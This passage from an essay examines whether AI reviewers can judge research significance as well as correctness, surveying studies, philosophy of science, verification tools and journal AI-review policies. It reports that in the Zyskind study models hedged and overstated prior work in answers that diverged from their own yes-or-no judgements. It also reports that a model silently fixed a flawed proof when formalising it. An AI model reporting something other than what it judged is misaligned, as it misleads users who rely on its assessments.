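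There is little direct evidence on whether models can judge depth. There seems to be no published experiment in which research mathematicians and the strongest models of late 2026 judge the depth of the same new theorems. Gangloff suggests asking experts to rate matched pairs, and machine-checked proofs would make this easier. For example, researchers could collect 200 new theorems from one field whose proofs Lean has accepted, pair those with proofs of similar length, and delete any remarks about importance. A model and several specialists would independently choose the deeper theorem in each pair. If the model agreed with the panel as often as an additional specialist did, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't recognise depth. Including some theorems the model had proved would show whether it judged its own work any better than other people's.

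## Why might significance be harder to judge than correctness?

The experiments don't settle whether LLMs judge significance worse than correctness, because most used older models, a rough proxy or a single overall score. There are also general arguments for expecting a gap. A better model could close a gap that comes from how companies build and train LLMs today, but one that comes from the nature of significance would limit any judge, perhaps including humans.

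### Evidence outside the paper

One argument is about where a reviewer has to look for evidence:

1. A reviewer can check whether a paper is correct by using the paper itself, with its data and code.
2. Whether the paper matters depends on what other researchers have already done and what they will do next.
3. An LLM can read the paper, but its training data stop at some date and contain nothing about the future.
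4. An LLM will therefore judge correctness better than significance.

A model that had only the salt-water paper, for example, might not realise that anyone could read its numbers off an existing curve.

The best reply is that models can search the literature and have read more of it than any reviewer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?*, note that even experienced reviewers may disagree about novelty, and that the rapid growth of publications has made it harder to identify. That growth is a bigger problem for people than for models.

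*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), the newest test of this reply, suggests that models often have information that they leave out of their answers. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers that a language-modelling conference had just accepted. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Six leading models first gave an ordinary answer about whether anyone had studied each question. In a separate session, with the same retrieved papers, they had to answer yes or no.

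When asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether each question had already been answered, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" for 98% of them, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly said that the question was open. The models' ordinary answers typically described a question as open but also described earlier work as having mostly answered it. Every question in this set was open, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. But on another set, which mixed open and answered questions, the six models' yes-or-no answers were 89% to 99% accurate.

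The closest earlier paper causes much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced it with a paper that shared only the topic, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The models also exaggerated what earlier papers had done. Of their 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered one of the 40 questions, 34 were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 wrong claims. More capable models judged more accurately, but what they reported differed more from what they judged.

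This is a fault of present systems, and it seems fixable. When Zyskind built answers from a template that put the model's own yes-or-no judgement first and then its separate check of the closest paper, the share of Astra's answers that plainly said an open question was open rose from 8% to 95%.

However, Zyskind's test is about originality, and Zyskind points out that an open question can still lead to only a small contribution. A model might establish by searching that nobody has measured the boiling point of salt water at those forty concentrations, but that would not show whether the measurements matter.

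Neither people nor models can look up what a field will do with a result. Specialists may have an advantage if they know things that nobody has published, such as which experiments have failed in other laboratories, but a model could learn those too if someone told it.

Checking correctness can also require knowledge from outside the paper. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gives an example in *The Republic of Science* (1962). In 1947, the physicist Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred surprisingly large amounts of energy to it. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing. They rejected the result because of what they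 knew about the rest of physics.

### Training without an answer key

A second argument is about how models learn:

1. LLMs improve fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check, because they can practise those tasks over and over.
2. Programs can check much of what makes a paper correct, such as its arithmetic, its code and sometimes its proofs.
3. No program can check whether a paper matters.
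4. LLMs will therefore get better at judging correctness faster than they get better at judging significance.

Tong and colleagues write that training on checkable answers has brought large gains in mathematics and programming but is hard to apply to open-ended tasks such as judging research. The usual alternative, paying people to rate a model's answers, is expensive, and individual raters' preferences may not match those of a whole community.

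The best reply to the argument is to judge significance by the community's own behaviour, such as which papers it cites. The Scientific Judge paper took this approach and showed that a model can learn to predict citations. To defend the idea that a community can set a standard, the paper cites Hume, who thought that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste when they agree, and Kant, who thought that judging by taste involves taking other people's likely judgements into account.

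Citations only loosely resemble the joint verdict Hume had in mind. Citation counts include everyone who cites a paper, qualified or not, and many citations express no verdict. A researcher may cite a paper to criticise it, or because it supplied some data. Direct comparisons by experts would be closer to Hume's standard, but far fewer exist.

Community feedback is also much slower than a proof check. A model can write a proof, check it with Lean, and try again if it fails, as often as its developers can afford. But the community may take years to judge a new paper, and developers can't speed that up by buying more computers. They can train the model on old papers, but it will then learn what mattered in the past.

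The argument has another weakness. Many flaws that make a paper incorrect, such as the choice of patients in the sepsis study, can't be checked automatically, and some questions about the value of research have measurable answers. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed experts at choosing experiments on problems where a score showed which choices had worked. If LLMs' ability depends on whether answers can be checked, they should be good at the checkable parts of both correctness and significance, and weaker at the rest. This may be true of present systems, but it would change if developers found a good way to train them on questions without clear answers.

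### Learning from past judgements

A related worry is that a model trained on the past will be too conservative:

1. An LLM learns what is important from text that records what scientists have valued so far.
2. It will therefore favour papers that resemble the ones they valued.
3. Important work often departs from what came before.
4. An LLM will therefore undervalue some of the most important papers.

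The same pressure exists in science without LLMs. Polanyi thought scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The first two criteria encourage conformity, because scientists assess them by what they already believe, while the third encourages dissent. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress original work for a time, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out "cranks and dabblers".

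So the obvious reply is that people reject unusual work too. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) offers some evidence, using an index of how disruptive a paper is. In its usual form, the index is

$$D = \frac{n_P - n_B}{n_P + n_B + n_R}$$

Here $n_P$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_B$ is the number that cite both, and $n_R$ is the number that cite only the references. $D$ is close to 1 if later papers cite the paper but not its references. It is close to −1 if they nearly always cite both, which suggests that the paper developed an existing line of research.

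More disruptive papers tended to get lower scores from both human reviewers and LLMs. One interpretation in *Pre-review to Peer review* is that work which consolidates a field is easier to recognise. But disruption isn't the same as importance, because a paper that hardly anyone reads can score well on the disruption index if the few papers that cite it don't also cite its references. Reviewers would be right to mark such a paper down.

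Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the worry more directly. Kousha and Thelwall report that Huang's team asked six LLMs to assess the originality of 965 biomedical papers. For each paper, the models were given its title and abstract and those of five earlier related papers. One set contained Nobel Prize work, other papers by the same laureates, and random papers. The other contained papers classed as disruptive, developmental or general using a disruption index. The models could tell the levels of originality apart to some extent, but they were "overly lenient".

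These models seem to have given ordinary papers too much credit, whereas the argument predicts a conservative judge that is too harsh on original ones. Such leniency is also a serious fault in a reviewer, because rating nearly every paper as original doesn't help anyone find the exceptional ones.

But Huang and colleagues' test was easier than an editor's task. The argument is about papers that a field has not yet absorbed, whereas the prize-winning discoveries were already in textbooks when the models were trained. A model could therefore recognise them as important without seeing what made them original at the time. Comparing papers by the same laureate removes some of the effect of a famous name, but not this hindsight.

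Two smaller studies are closer to that situation, and both suggest that some models are more conservative than people. Human funders favoured more novel grant proposals, but GPT-4o showed no such preference. In Guo's test, GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the award-winning papers. But Gemini 4 Argon ranked such papers highly, so learning from the past doesn't make every model miss them. Models can also learn from the many past cases of neglected work that turned out to matter.

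People are conservative too, but this matters less in a whole field than in a single reviewer, because members of a field can disagree. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn points out that Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If nobody had found other reasons to prefer it, Kuhn writes, Copernicus's work might have been forgotten. The idea could survive rejection by most astronomers as long as a few disagreed with them. That safeguard would weaken if every journal relied on the same model.

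Any judge that learns from experience, human or machine, will have some trouble assessing work unlike anything it has seen. Some judges will have more trouble than others, and how journals use a judge will determine whether its mistakes spread.

### Weighing many considerations

Another argument compares the kinds of reasoning that the two judgements require:

1. One error can be enough to refute a claim, and a reviewer who finds it can stop there.
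2. Significance depends on several considerations that can conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.
3. LLMs are better at finding a specific fault than at weighing considerations.
4. LLMs will therefore judge correctness better than significance.

Polanyi divides scientific value into three parts that can conflict: accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. In his view, physics studies duller things than biology but makes up for it with greater accuracy and wide scope. A reviewer comparing a paper from each field would have to decide how much accuracy a given amount of interest is worth.

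This is hard even when every criterion gives a clear ranking. Suppose three papers, A, B and C, rank as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Wider importance | B | C | A |
| Intrinsic interest | C | A | B |

Paper A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two, so a reviewer who goes by the majority of criteria can't name a best paper. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no rule that uses only the rankings can always give a consistent overall order and also meet three modest conditions: an option that ranks above another on every criterion also ranks above it overall, the overall order of any two options depends only on how those two rank against each other on each criterion, and no single criterion always determines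 the overall order.

The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains how his argument threatens science's rationality. If Okasha is right, virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and scope can't determine which theory is best. One way out is to consider how much theories differ on each virtue, as well as how they rank. If one paper is far more interesting than another and only slightly less accurate, a reviewer can reasonably prefer it. But that requires a common scale for accuracy and interest, which reviewers have to supply themselves.

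Arrow's theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so it doesn't explain why an LLM would be worse than a person at weighing considerations. There is some evidence, though, that current LLMs are worse. In Guo's tests, models that noticed the same discrepancy in a paper disagreed about how much it mattered.

The best reply is that correctness is often a matter of degree too. Okasha's argument was about choosing theories, which is closer to judging correctness than significance. Kuhn also listed five things that scientists want from theories: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Each is imprecise, and they often conflict. The oxygen theory of combustion explained why substances gain or lose weight in chemical reactions but, unlike the older phlogiston theory, could not explain why metals are more alike than the ores they come from. To judge which theory was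 more accurate, chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

Even the simplicity of a system depended on what an astronomer wanted to do with it. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of its movements, while Ptolemy needed two. But predicting where a planet would be on a given night took about the same amount of work in both systems.

Modern checks such as replication raise similar problems. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) points out that researchers have no well-justified rule for when a replication has succeeded. A real effect can fail to replicate because the new study is too small, and a false one can replicate reliably if every study shares the same flaw. For example, if a benchmark's test questions have leaked into an AI system's training data, the system will do well every time someone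 repeats the test. Hullman adds that a finding that holds in 80% of reasonable analyses of the data is not necessarily 80% likely to be true, because the analyses aren't a random sample.

In the sepsis paper, the doctors' choice of patients undermines the claim that the drug caused the lower death rate, but it doesn't show that the drug fails. If the analysis had adjusted for how ill each patient was, a reviewer would have to decide how much doubt remained.

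The idea that one error settles whether a paper is correct applies best to proofs and calculations. Broad questions about correctness require as much weighing of considerations as questions about significance do. Some questions about significance, such as how many people die of sepsis each year, require almost none. A model that was bad at weighing considerations would therefore struggle with the hardest parts of judging both correctness and significance.

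### Is there a fact to find?

The most ambitious argument would apply to any system, however capable:

1. A paper is significant only in relation to the interests of some group.
2. Which interests to have is a question of values, and two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong.
3. There is therefore no fact about how significant a paper is.
4. A judge can be accurate only if there is a fact to be accurate about.
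5. No AI system can therefore judge significance accurately.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that significance depends on a group's interests. He compares science to map-making, as Brown explains in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (2010). A subway map that distorts distances and leaves out hills suits passengers but would be useless to hikers. No atlas could serve every purpose, and Kitcher thinks no single list of important truths could suit everybody. People have proposed general goals for science, such as finding the laws of nature, but Kitcher asks why achieving them would be valuable and finds no answer that is independent of people's interests.

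Kitcher represents a field's priorities with a "significance graph", a network of questions, techniques and findings. An arrow from one item to another shows that the first gives significance to the second. Significance ultimately comes from practical goals or from questions that people are naturally curious about. For example, the goal of preventing deaths gives significance to the question of which drugs treat sepsis, and that question gives significance to a method for running trials in intensive care. The graph changes over time. If engineers designed a desalination plant that needed exact boiling points, the salt-water paper would become significant even though its text had not changed.

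The argument that there are no facts about significance because it depends on values is much weaker. Maps are useful only relative to a purpose, but there is still a definite answer to whether a subway map is useful to a hiker. Similarly, once a group's goals are settled, whether a paper helps to achieve them is a factual question. Most of the arrows in Kitcher's graph are claims of this kind, and a model could get them right or wrong.

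The argument is stronger for the choice of goals. According to *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, people can legitimately hold contradictory values, whereas if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is mistaken. The chapter also objects to calling scientists' criteria for choosing theories "values", because the word suggests that people can choose these criteria freely. Accuracy, for instance, isn't optional in the way that an interest in beetles is.

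Brown's main objection is that Kitcher relies too much on natural curiosity and a shared sense of what healthy curiosity looks like. Brown doubts that people would agree on what is interesting without some further reason. He instead follows the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey and looks at how problems arise from concrete situations. If Brown is right, judging significance requires knowing what difficulty the research responds to and whether that difficulty is genuine, which seems more like something a model could investigate. If significance depends on curiosity, as Kitcher holds, and people's curiosity varies widely, as Brown argues, a model has less agreement to learn from.

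Judging significance also raises the question of whose goals count. Longino (2002), in *Science and the Common Good*, identifies Kitcher's rejection of any single standard of significance as his main departure from earlier views, and says it opens many normative questions. Ideally, in Kitcher's view, representatives of citizens' preferences would deliberate about what science should study. A review of Kitcher's book in *American Scientist* lists the alternatives he contrasts with this ideal: scientists could set the agenda alone, they could share the decision with their funders (roughly what happens now), or a majority of the public could choose.

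A model trained on citations or acceptance decisions learns the standards of the people who cite and accept papers. If Kitcher's ideal deliberation is the right standard, nobody can collect its verdicts as training data, because it has never taken place.

### Does predicting a verdict amount to judging?

Even if significance is only what a community values, a later model might learn to predict what that community will value, since this is a fact about people. Lu and colleagues leave this possibility open when they write that significance depends on "what a field run by people will value", and that models don't yet make that judgement as editors do.

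Polanyi explains how thousands of specialists can have a joint opinion that no single person holds in full. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these neighbourhoods overlap all the way from astronomy to medicine. An LLM that has read papers from every field might reproduce the joint opinion better than any one scientist could. Kuhn, writing about theories, asked what better criterion there could be than "the decision of the scientific group". If there is none, a model that reliably predicted that decision would meet the highest standard available.

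However, predicting a verdict doesn't require judging anything. A bookmaker could forecast a literary prize from the judges' past choices and the publishers' reputations without opening any of the novels, while a literary critic might make the same forecast because of what is in them. One way to tell the two apart is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name on the cover, and see whether the forecast changes. The experiments in which better presentation raised AI reviewers' scores suggest that current models are partly like the bookmaker. Human reviewers may be too, and a future model might pass the test.

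Any model whose only job is to predict the community's verdict is also wrong by definition whenever it disagrees with the community, whereas a judge can disagree and turn out to be right. Polanyi thought that scientists judge a problem mainly by accepted standards, but that their own work may require those standards to change. Developers could ask a model to predict the community's verdict in fifty years, which would avoid some of today's mistakes. But fifty-year verdicts exist only for old papers, and the standards may have changed since.

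Prediction also gets harder to test once people rely on it. Suppose a committee's score for a paper is

$$V = aM + (1-a)H$$

where $M$ is the model's prediction, $H$ is what the committee would have thought on its own, and $a$ is how much weight the committee gives the model. If $M$ and $H$ vary equally and are completely unrelated, the correlation between the model's prediction and the committee's score is

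$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a)^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.32 if the committee gives the model a quarter of the weight and 0.71 if it gives the model half. The second figure would look impressive, even though the model has no information about what the committee values.

Relying on one model could also weaken the process that produces the verdict. Polanyi compares science to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each looking for the next piece to add. He argues that if a single authority directed them, the group would achieve no more than that authority could alone. Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, traces a related idea to Mill, Peirce and Popper, who all thought that criticism between people was central to establishing knowledge. This applies to correctness as well as significance, and a model could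 take part in the criticism if it gave reasons and answered objections, but not if it only predicted the outcome. To test such a model's predictions, a journal would need some reviewers who had never seen them.

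## Can checking be kept apart from judging?

The position that AI should check papers but not judge them works only if a machine can do one without the other. In June 2026 Hullman argued that many of the checks researchers want to automate involve judging a paper's value.

### Integrity checks and quality filters

Some checks establish whether a paper is what it claims to be by looking for plagiarism, invented citations, and results that its own code and data don't reproduce. Hullman calls this integrity filtering. These checks catch basic problems, but a paper can pass them and still be bad science. The salt-water paper would pass, and so would the sepsis paper if its data were real and its code ran.

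Epistemic filtering is Hullman's term for using signals such as robustness, replication or preregistration to rank papers, reject them or decide which ones get attention. These signals don't reliably separate good papers from bad ones, so a venue that filters this way is deciding what kind of science it prefers.

Hullman looked at 40 papers from the previous two years on AI and the evaluation of science, and kept the 23 that linked something a machine can detect to the quality of research. The proposed signals include code that reproduces the reported numbers, results that hold up on new data, statistical significance and novelty. Many of the papers also propose using these signals to direct attention. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), for instance, describes methodological rigour and coherent argument as "objective" criteria that could be used to decide which papers get human review.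 Because Hullman left out papers that made no link to quality, the survey shows that people propose such filters but not how common the proposals are.

Even integrity checks sometimes require a judgment about what counts as passing. For example, some ways of training an AI system give a different result every time, so someone has to decide how close a rerun must come to the published figure.

### Robustness and replication

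Teams given the same data and the same question, such as whether football players with darker skin get more red cards, often reach different conclusions. A multiverse analysis shows this variation by running every reasonable combination of analytic choices. Several papers in Hullman's survey recommend making it standard, because AI makes it easy to try hundreds of analyses and report only the most favorable one.

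Suppose an analyst of the sepsis data faces five yes-or-no choices, which gives 32 possible analyses. One choice is whether to adjust for how ill the patients were. The drug appears to save lives in all 16 analyses without the adjustment, but in only 4 of the 16 with it. A tool could truthfully report that the result holds in 20 of 32 analyses, or 63%. But the unadjusted analyses all share the flaw that makes the paper unreliable, and without them the figure is 25%. The percentage depends largely on which analyses are included, and Hullman notes that experts in the same field regularly disagree about that.

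Running more of these checks won't settle the question, because reviewers would still have no rule for interpreting the results. Hullman describes a model by Fishman and Sekeres (2026) in which economics papers, which now report about 50 checks, would need about 7,000 to keep the rate of false discoveries the same once AI makes analyses easy to run.

A defender of verification could reply that choosing analyses is a judgement about correctness, not about whether sepsis research matters. I think this is right about the example, which shows that checking takes expertise but not that it takes a view of a paper's importance. Importance becomes relevant when a venue ranks papers by the result of the check. Such a ranking could favour the salt-water paper, which would survive almost any change of analysis, over a new method, which often works well in some settings and badly in others. Hullman suggests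 that a robustness filter might have discouraged early work on LLMs.

Ranking by replication can go wrong in the same way. A real improvement can fail to replicate in small tests, while an apparent improvement caused by leaked test questions replicates nearly every time, so a venue could rank the false result above the true one.

Nobody can observe a study's true replication rate. If three of five attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Whether a claim replicates also depends on how it is worded. A method claimed to improve performance on unfamiliar data may help only with one style of prompt. The broad claim then fails to replicate, although a narrower one would have passed.

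Human reviewers rarely look at a study's preregistered plan, but an AI reviewer could compare it with the paper every time. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals in which only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. However, requiring preregistration would penalise exploratory research, and an unplanned analysis can be valid if the statistics account for how the researchers arrived at it.

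### What is a signal supposed to show?

Hullman would allow AI in reviewing but wants developers to state what signal their tool detects, what quality they think it indicates, which decision it should inform and what has to be true for it to help. Hullman also wants them to explain how the signal can fail, how reviewers might misread it and how authors might adapt to it.

A worked example in Hullman's appendix shows why this matters. It uses a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology replication studies, and a reviewer who must decide whether to flag a result as fragile. The reviewer might care whether the true effect is large enough, relative to the noise, for a study like this one to detect it 80% of the time, or only whether the effect points in the right direction. The table shows how often the best possible reviewer would decide correctly.

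| Information the reviewer has | Is the effect strong enough? | Is the direction right? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Whether an exact replication succeeded | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Both signals help the reviewer judge the strength of the effect, but not its direction. Even after a failed replication, the reported direction is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the reviewer's best decision doesn't change.

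That result assumes that a needless flag is exactly as bad as a missed error. Suppose instead that missing an error is $k$ times as bad. If $p$ is the probability that the direction is wrong, the reviewer should flag the result when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Before any check, $p$ is 0.217. With $k = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, and no signal raises $p$ that far. With $k$ at about 3.6 the threshold equals $p$, so the reviewer has no preference and a failed replication is enough to decide the matter. Whether the check is useful to a journal therefore depends on how much harm the journal thinks an error would do.

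If a paper reports a sepsis drug's effect in the wrong direction, doctors would give patients a drug that kills them, so a journal should accept many false alarms to catch one such paper. It shouldn't accept that many for a paper on a hiccup cure. How much a paper matters thus affects how much evidence a reviewer should demand, but not whether that evidence is sound.

### Reporting checks without ranking papers

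Defenders of verification reasonably reply that the machine can report a failed replication and leave people to decide how bad an error would be. If it gives no score or ranking, it seems to have judged nothing.

But somebody still has to choose what to check, since a paper makes far more claims than anyone will test. The verification-first proposal by You et al. would have authors name one primary claim. Whoever wrote the sepsis paper would then have a reason to name "patients who received the drug died half as often", which is true, instead of "the drug halves deaths". A venue could run the same checks on every paper, but papers whose claims happen to fit those checks would look more trustworthy than equally good ones whose claims don't. An AI reviewer could choose what to check if it could identify the claims that the paper's argument depends on. The ratings that Kim et al. collected suggest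 that LLMs are fairly good at identifying them.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* leaves it to the researcher responsible for the work to state the claims and what would count as success. The list is then fixed before any tool runs, so that the AI can't swap a hard claim for an easier one. The procedure also grades mismatches between a claim and what the software tested. A mismatch is critical if the statement itself changed, major if a quantity differs or a claim went unchecked, and minor if only the form differs. An AI could apply most of this without judging the paper's importance. However, an editor needs to know whether a failure is serious enough to reject the paper, and the grade doesn't settle that.

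Hullman answers this reply mainly by pointing to how reviewers and researchers respond to the report. If a tool's developers can't say how to use a signal, the average reviewer probably won't know either, and in studies of AI-assisted decisions, people rely too heavily on whatever the system shows them. Hullman's blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even checks that only inform reviewers become "policy levers", because researchers put more effort into whatever the checks cover and less into things like better theory.

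For the same reason, Hullman rejects Baumann and colleagues' demand that AI reviewers be shown to resist gaming before use. Any system that directs attention using stand-ins for quality gives authors something to optimise, so no system could meet this demand.

These objections concern the effects of publishing checks, and they apply equally to a checklist that people fill in by hand. They show that choosing the checks is a decision about which research to encourage. A field can make that decision openly and revise it, which is roughly what Hullman asks for, and a machine can then carry out the checks. The objections don't show that a report of a failed replication contains an implicit judgment of the paper.

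### Is novelty something a machine can look up?

Novelty is harder to separate into checking and judging. A machine can look up whether an earlier paper exists, but deciding whether the new paper differs from it in a way that matters requires judgment.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that tries to do only the looking up:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a submission, picks out its main task and up to three claimed contributions, and writes 6 to 12 search queries.
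2. An academic search engine runs the queries, and filters narrow the results to between 60 and 80 papers. For one submission they cut 2,328 results to 73.
3. Claude organises the papers closest to the main task into a map of the field. It also compares each claimed contribution with the full text of related papers, one paper at a time, and answers that the earlier paper can refute the claim to novelty, that it cannot, or that the relationship is unclear.
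4. Every "can refute" verdict needs a quotation from both papers. A program looks for the quotations in the texts and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it doesn't find them.

The last step is a good safeguard against invented evidence. But an earlier paper refutes a claim if its ideas, methods or findings are "substantially similar", and the system can't determine what counts as substantial by matching quotations. Suppose it finds an old paper that measured the boiling point of salt water at forty other concentrations. The quotations from both papers would be genuine, but whether the old paper undermines the new one would depend on whether anyone needs the boiling points at the concentrations in between.

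Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a "cannot refute" verdict establishes neither novelty nor importance and that nobody should reject a paper based on the system's output alone. The verdict also covers partial overlap and cases where the quotation check failed, so it is weaker than it sounds. The system can't reliably read formulas and doesn't analyse figures, so it may miss what is new in a mathematical paper. The team ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 and published the reports, but had not yet compared them with reviewers' opinions.

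Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, did make that comparison, with a system that also gives an overall verdict on novelty. They collected human reviewers' comments on the novelty of 182 ICLR 2025 submissions. Their system, which used GPT-4.1, found the 20 most relevant earlier papers for each submission and wrote its own assessment. It reached the same conclusion as a human reviewer 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed 62.8% of the time. Its reasoning matched a human's in 86.5% of cases, compared with 65.1% between humans.

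The system's measured agreement with human reviewers is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, turned the reviewers' scattered comments into the reference answers, and judged whether the two agreed. Afzal and colleagues also designed the system's instructions by studying reviews of the same 182 papers. When three doctoral students compared the system's assessments with human ones, the system's were preferred in 36% of comparisons and tied in 41%, which suggests similar quality rather than a clear lead. When the system disagreed with the human verdict, it was usually more favourable to the paper.

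Some reviewers of a protein-design paper thought its technique was new, while others knew the field's history and recognised that earlier work had used the same kind of technique. A search could settle that disagreement. On another paper, half the reviewers looked for novelty in the method and the rest looked for it in the application, and they came to opposite conclusions. They could have disagreed even if they had all read the same earlier papers. Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that a system with one consistent standard might remove useful differences of this kind and miss work that changes a field.

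Without special instructions, older LLMs rarely criticised a paper's novelty. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang et al., 2025) compared expert reviews of 676 ICLR papers with reviews by eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and labelled each strength and weakness by topic. The models concentrated on technical validity. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the experts' points a model caught with how many of its own points matched theirs, the models averaged 0.77 for validity and 0.13 for weaknesses in novelty.

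This fits the idea that LLMs are better at checking than at judging, but the models were given only the paper, and nobody can criticise novelty well without knowing the earlier work. The tendency is also easy to change. After Shin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on expert reviews, it criticised novelty about as often as people did, but its points matched the experts' on the same papers less well than before, with the overall score falling from 0.35 to 0.31. It had apparently learned how often reviewers criticise novelty, but not which papers deserve it. In Guo's tests, newer Claude models also criticised novelty more than their predecessors, which may or may not mean that they judge it better.

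Another approach does not use the literature. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan, 2026) used GPT-4o to extract the novelty claims from a paper's introduction and check whether the methods section supports them. Four scientists compared GPT-4o's reviews of 20 papers with the human reviews and rated the overlap in concerns at 3.29 out of 5 on average. The two more experienced scientists averaged 3.75 and the other two 2.83, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

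Comments on novelty matched most closely, according to an automatic measure of similarity in wording and meaning. But two comments can score as similar because they discuss the same technique, even if one reviewer thinks it is new enough and the other doesn't.

One paper in the study claimed the "first scalable and reliable method" for generating a certain kind of training data. GPT-4o found that the methods section did describe such a method, but also that programmers had already used the underlying idea, feedback from running code, for related tasks. A human reviewer made much the same point and listed earlier systems. The facts were then fairly clear, but the reviewer still had to decide whether extending the idea to ordinary language was enough of an advance.

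### What does a proof checker certify?

Checking should be easiest to separate from judging in formal proof, since the proof assistant Lean either accepts a proof or doesn't. But Lean checks a formal version of the mathematics, and that version may differ from what the author wrote.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a false proof of a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. An author who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the written argument was sound.

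The formal statement can also be wrong. Suppose an author defines $n$ as the smallest number with some property that no number has. One standard way of writing "the smallest" in Lean gives 0 in this case, so Lean will accept theorems about a number that doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can detect every definition with this fault. This rules out a fully automatic guarantee, though people can still settle particular cases.

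AI systems have also done badly at this in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for meaning. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who went through them found none accurate.

Sometimes only the author can say what a claim means. The ambiguous claim in the trial of *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* was that the largest value of $xe^{-x}$, for $x \geq 0$, is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is meant to be exact.

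The most important case so far is OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Lean has confirmed the theorem. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't always follow the written one. In one lemma, the written proof controls $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs $m+5$. They say only that Lean hasn't checked the written lemma, not that it is wrong.

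GPT-6 Astra found the same discrepancy in under four minutes when asked to examine that lemma. The grading rule in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* counts a changed quantity like this as a major deviation. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the discrepancy, but it matters to one who wants to use the lemma in another proof where only four extra derivatives are available.

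## How have journals and conferences divided the work?

Journals and conferences had to write rules on AI reviewing before anyone had settled whether checking a paper's claims can be separated from judging its significance. Lu and colleagues collected the rules in force at 17 venues on 30 September 2026, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed computer science venues and a few general science journals. Few of the rules allow AI to check claims but not judge significance. Many let reviewers use a model to improve their English but not to criticise the paper, whether for a wrong equation or an uninteresting research question.

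| What a model may do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026, *Contemporary Accounting Research*, ICML 2026 (conservative policy) |
| Improve the wording of a review, and sometimes explain background | *The Accounting Review*, *Journal of Financial Economics*, *Nature*, CHI, NeurIPS 2025, ICML 2026 (permissive policy) |
| Check technical points | *Econometrica*, TMLR, ACL Rolling Review, STOC 2027 |
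| Write a full review alongside the human ones | AAAI-26, EMNLP 2026 |
| Anything the reviewer discloses | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

None of these venues asks a model to decide whether to accept a paper.

### Journals that bar uploads

Finance and accounting journals have different rules even within their own fields. *Contemporary Accounting Research* won't let referees use AI to polish a finished report. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, *The Accounting Review* and the *Journal of Accounting Research* allow some AI help with language but bar referees from uploading any part of a manuscript. The *Review of Financial Studies* allows uploads to tools that guarantee confidentiality, and the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts.

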